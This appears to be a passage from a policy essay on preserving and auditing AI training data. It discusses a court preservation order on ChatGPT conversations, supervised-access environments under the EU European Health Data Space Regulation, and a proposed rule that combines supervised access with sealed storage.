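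The amount of data kept under seal matters even when access is strictly limited. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy, and said it stored the conversations separately and let only a small legal and security team access them. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The order affected a vast number of people who had no connection to the dispute.

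If the data still exists, auditors can be given supervised access to it. They work in a secure environment, often on computers run by the operator or a public body, and a supervisor checks what they take out. The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 uses this design for research on health records. Users will need a permit and will be able to download only non-personal results. Most of the regulation's rules on such research apply from March 2029. The purposes it permits include testing and evaluating AI in medical devices.

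In such an environment, an auditor could check the labels on the woman's scans. A report that said only that 40 scans with the same implant were wrongly labeled could still identify her if the implant is rare, so the supervisor might ask for a vaguer description. Supervised access is better than sealed storage for finding unknown faults, because an auditor can examine the full dataset before anyone knows which records matter.

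Supervised access doesn't stop the operator from deleting the data before the auditor arrives. Sealed storage preserves the data, but it is useful only if an independent auditor has the right to open it. A workable rule would combine the two, with a short period of supervised access to the whole dataset after a model goes on sale and longer sealed storage only for records connected to a documented fault. Someone other than the operator should decide which records those are. EU law already contains parts of such a rule, but the AI Office's power to order retention doesn't extend to medical devices, and independent researchers have no general right to see training data.
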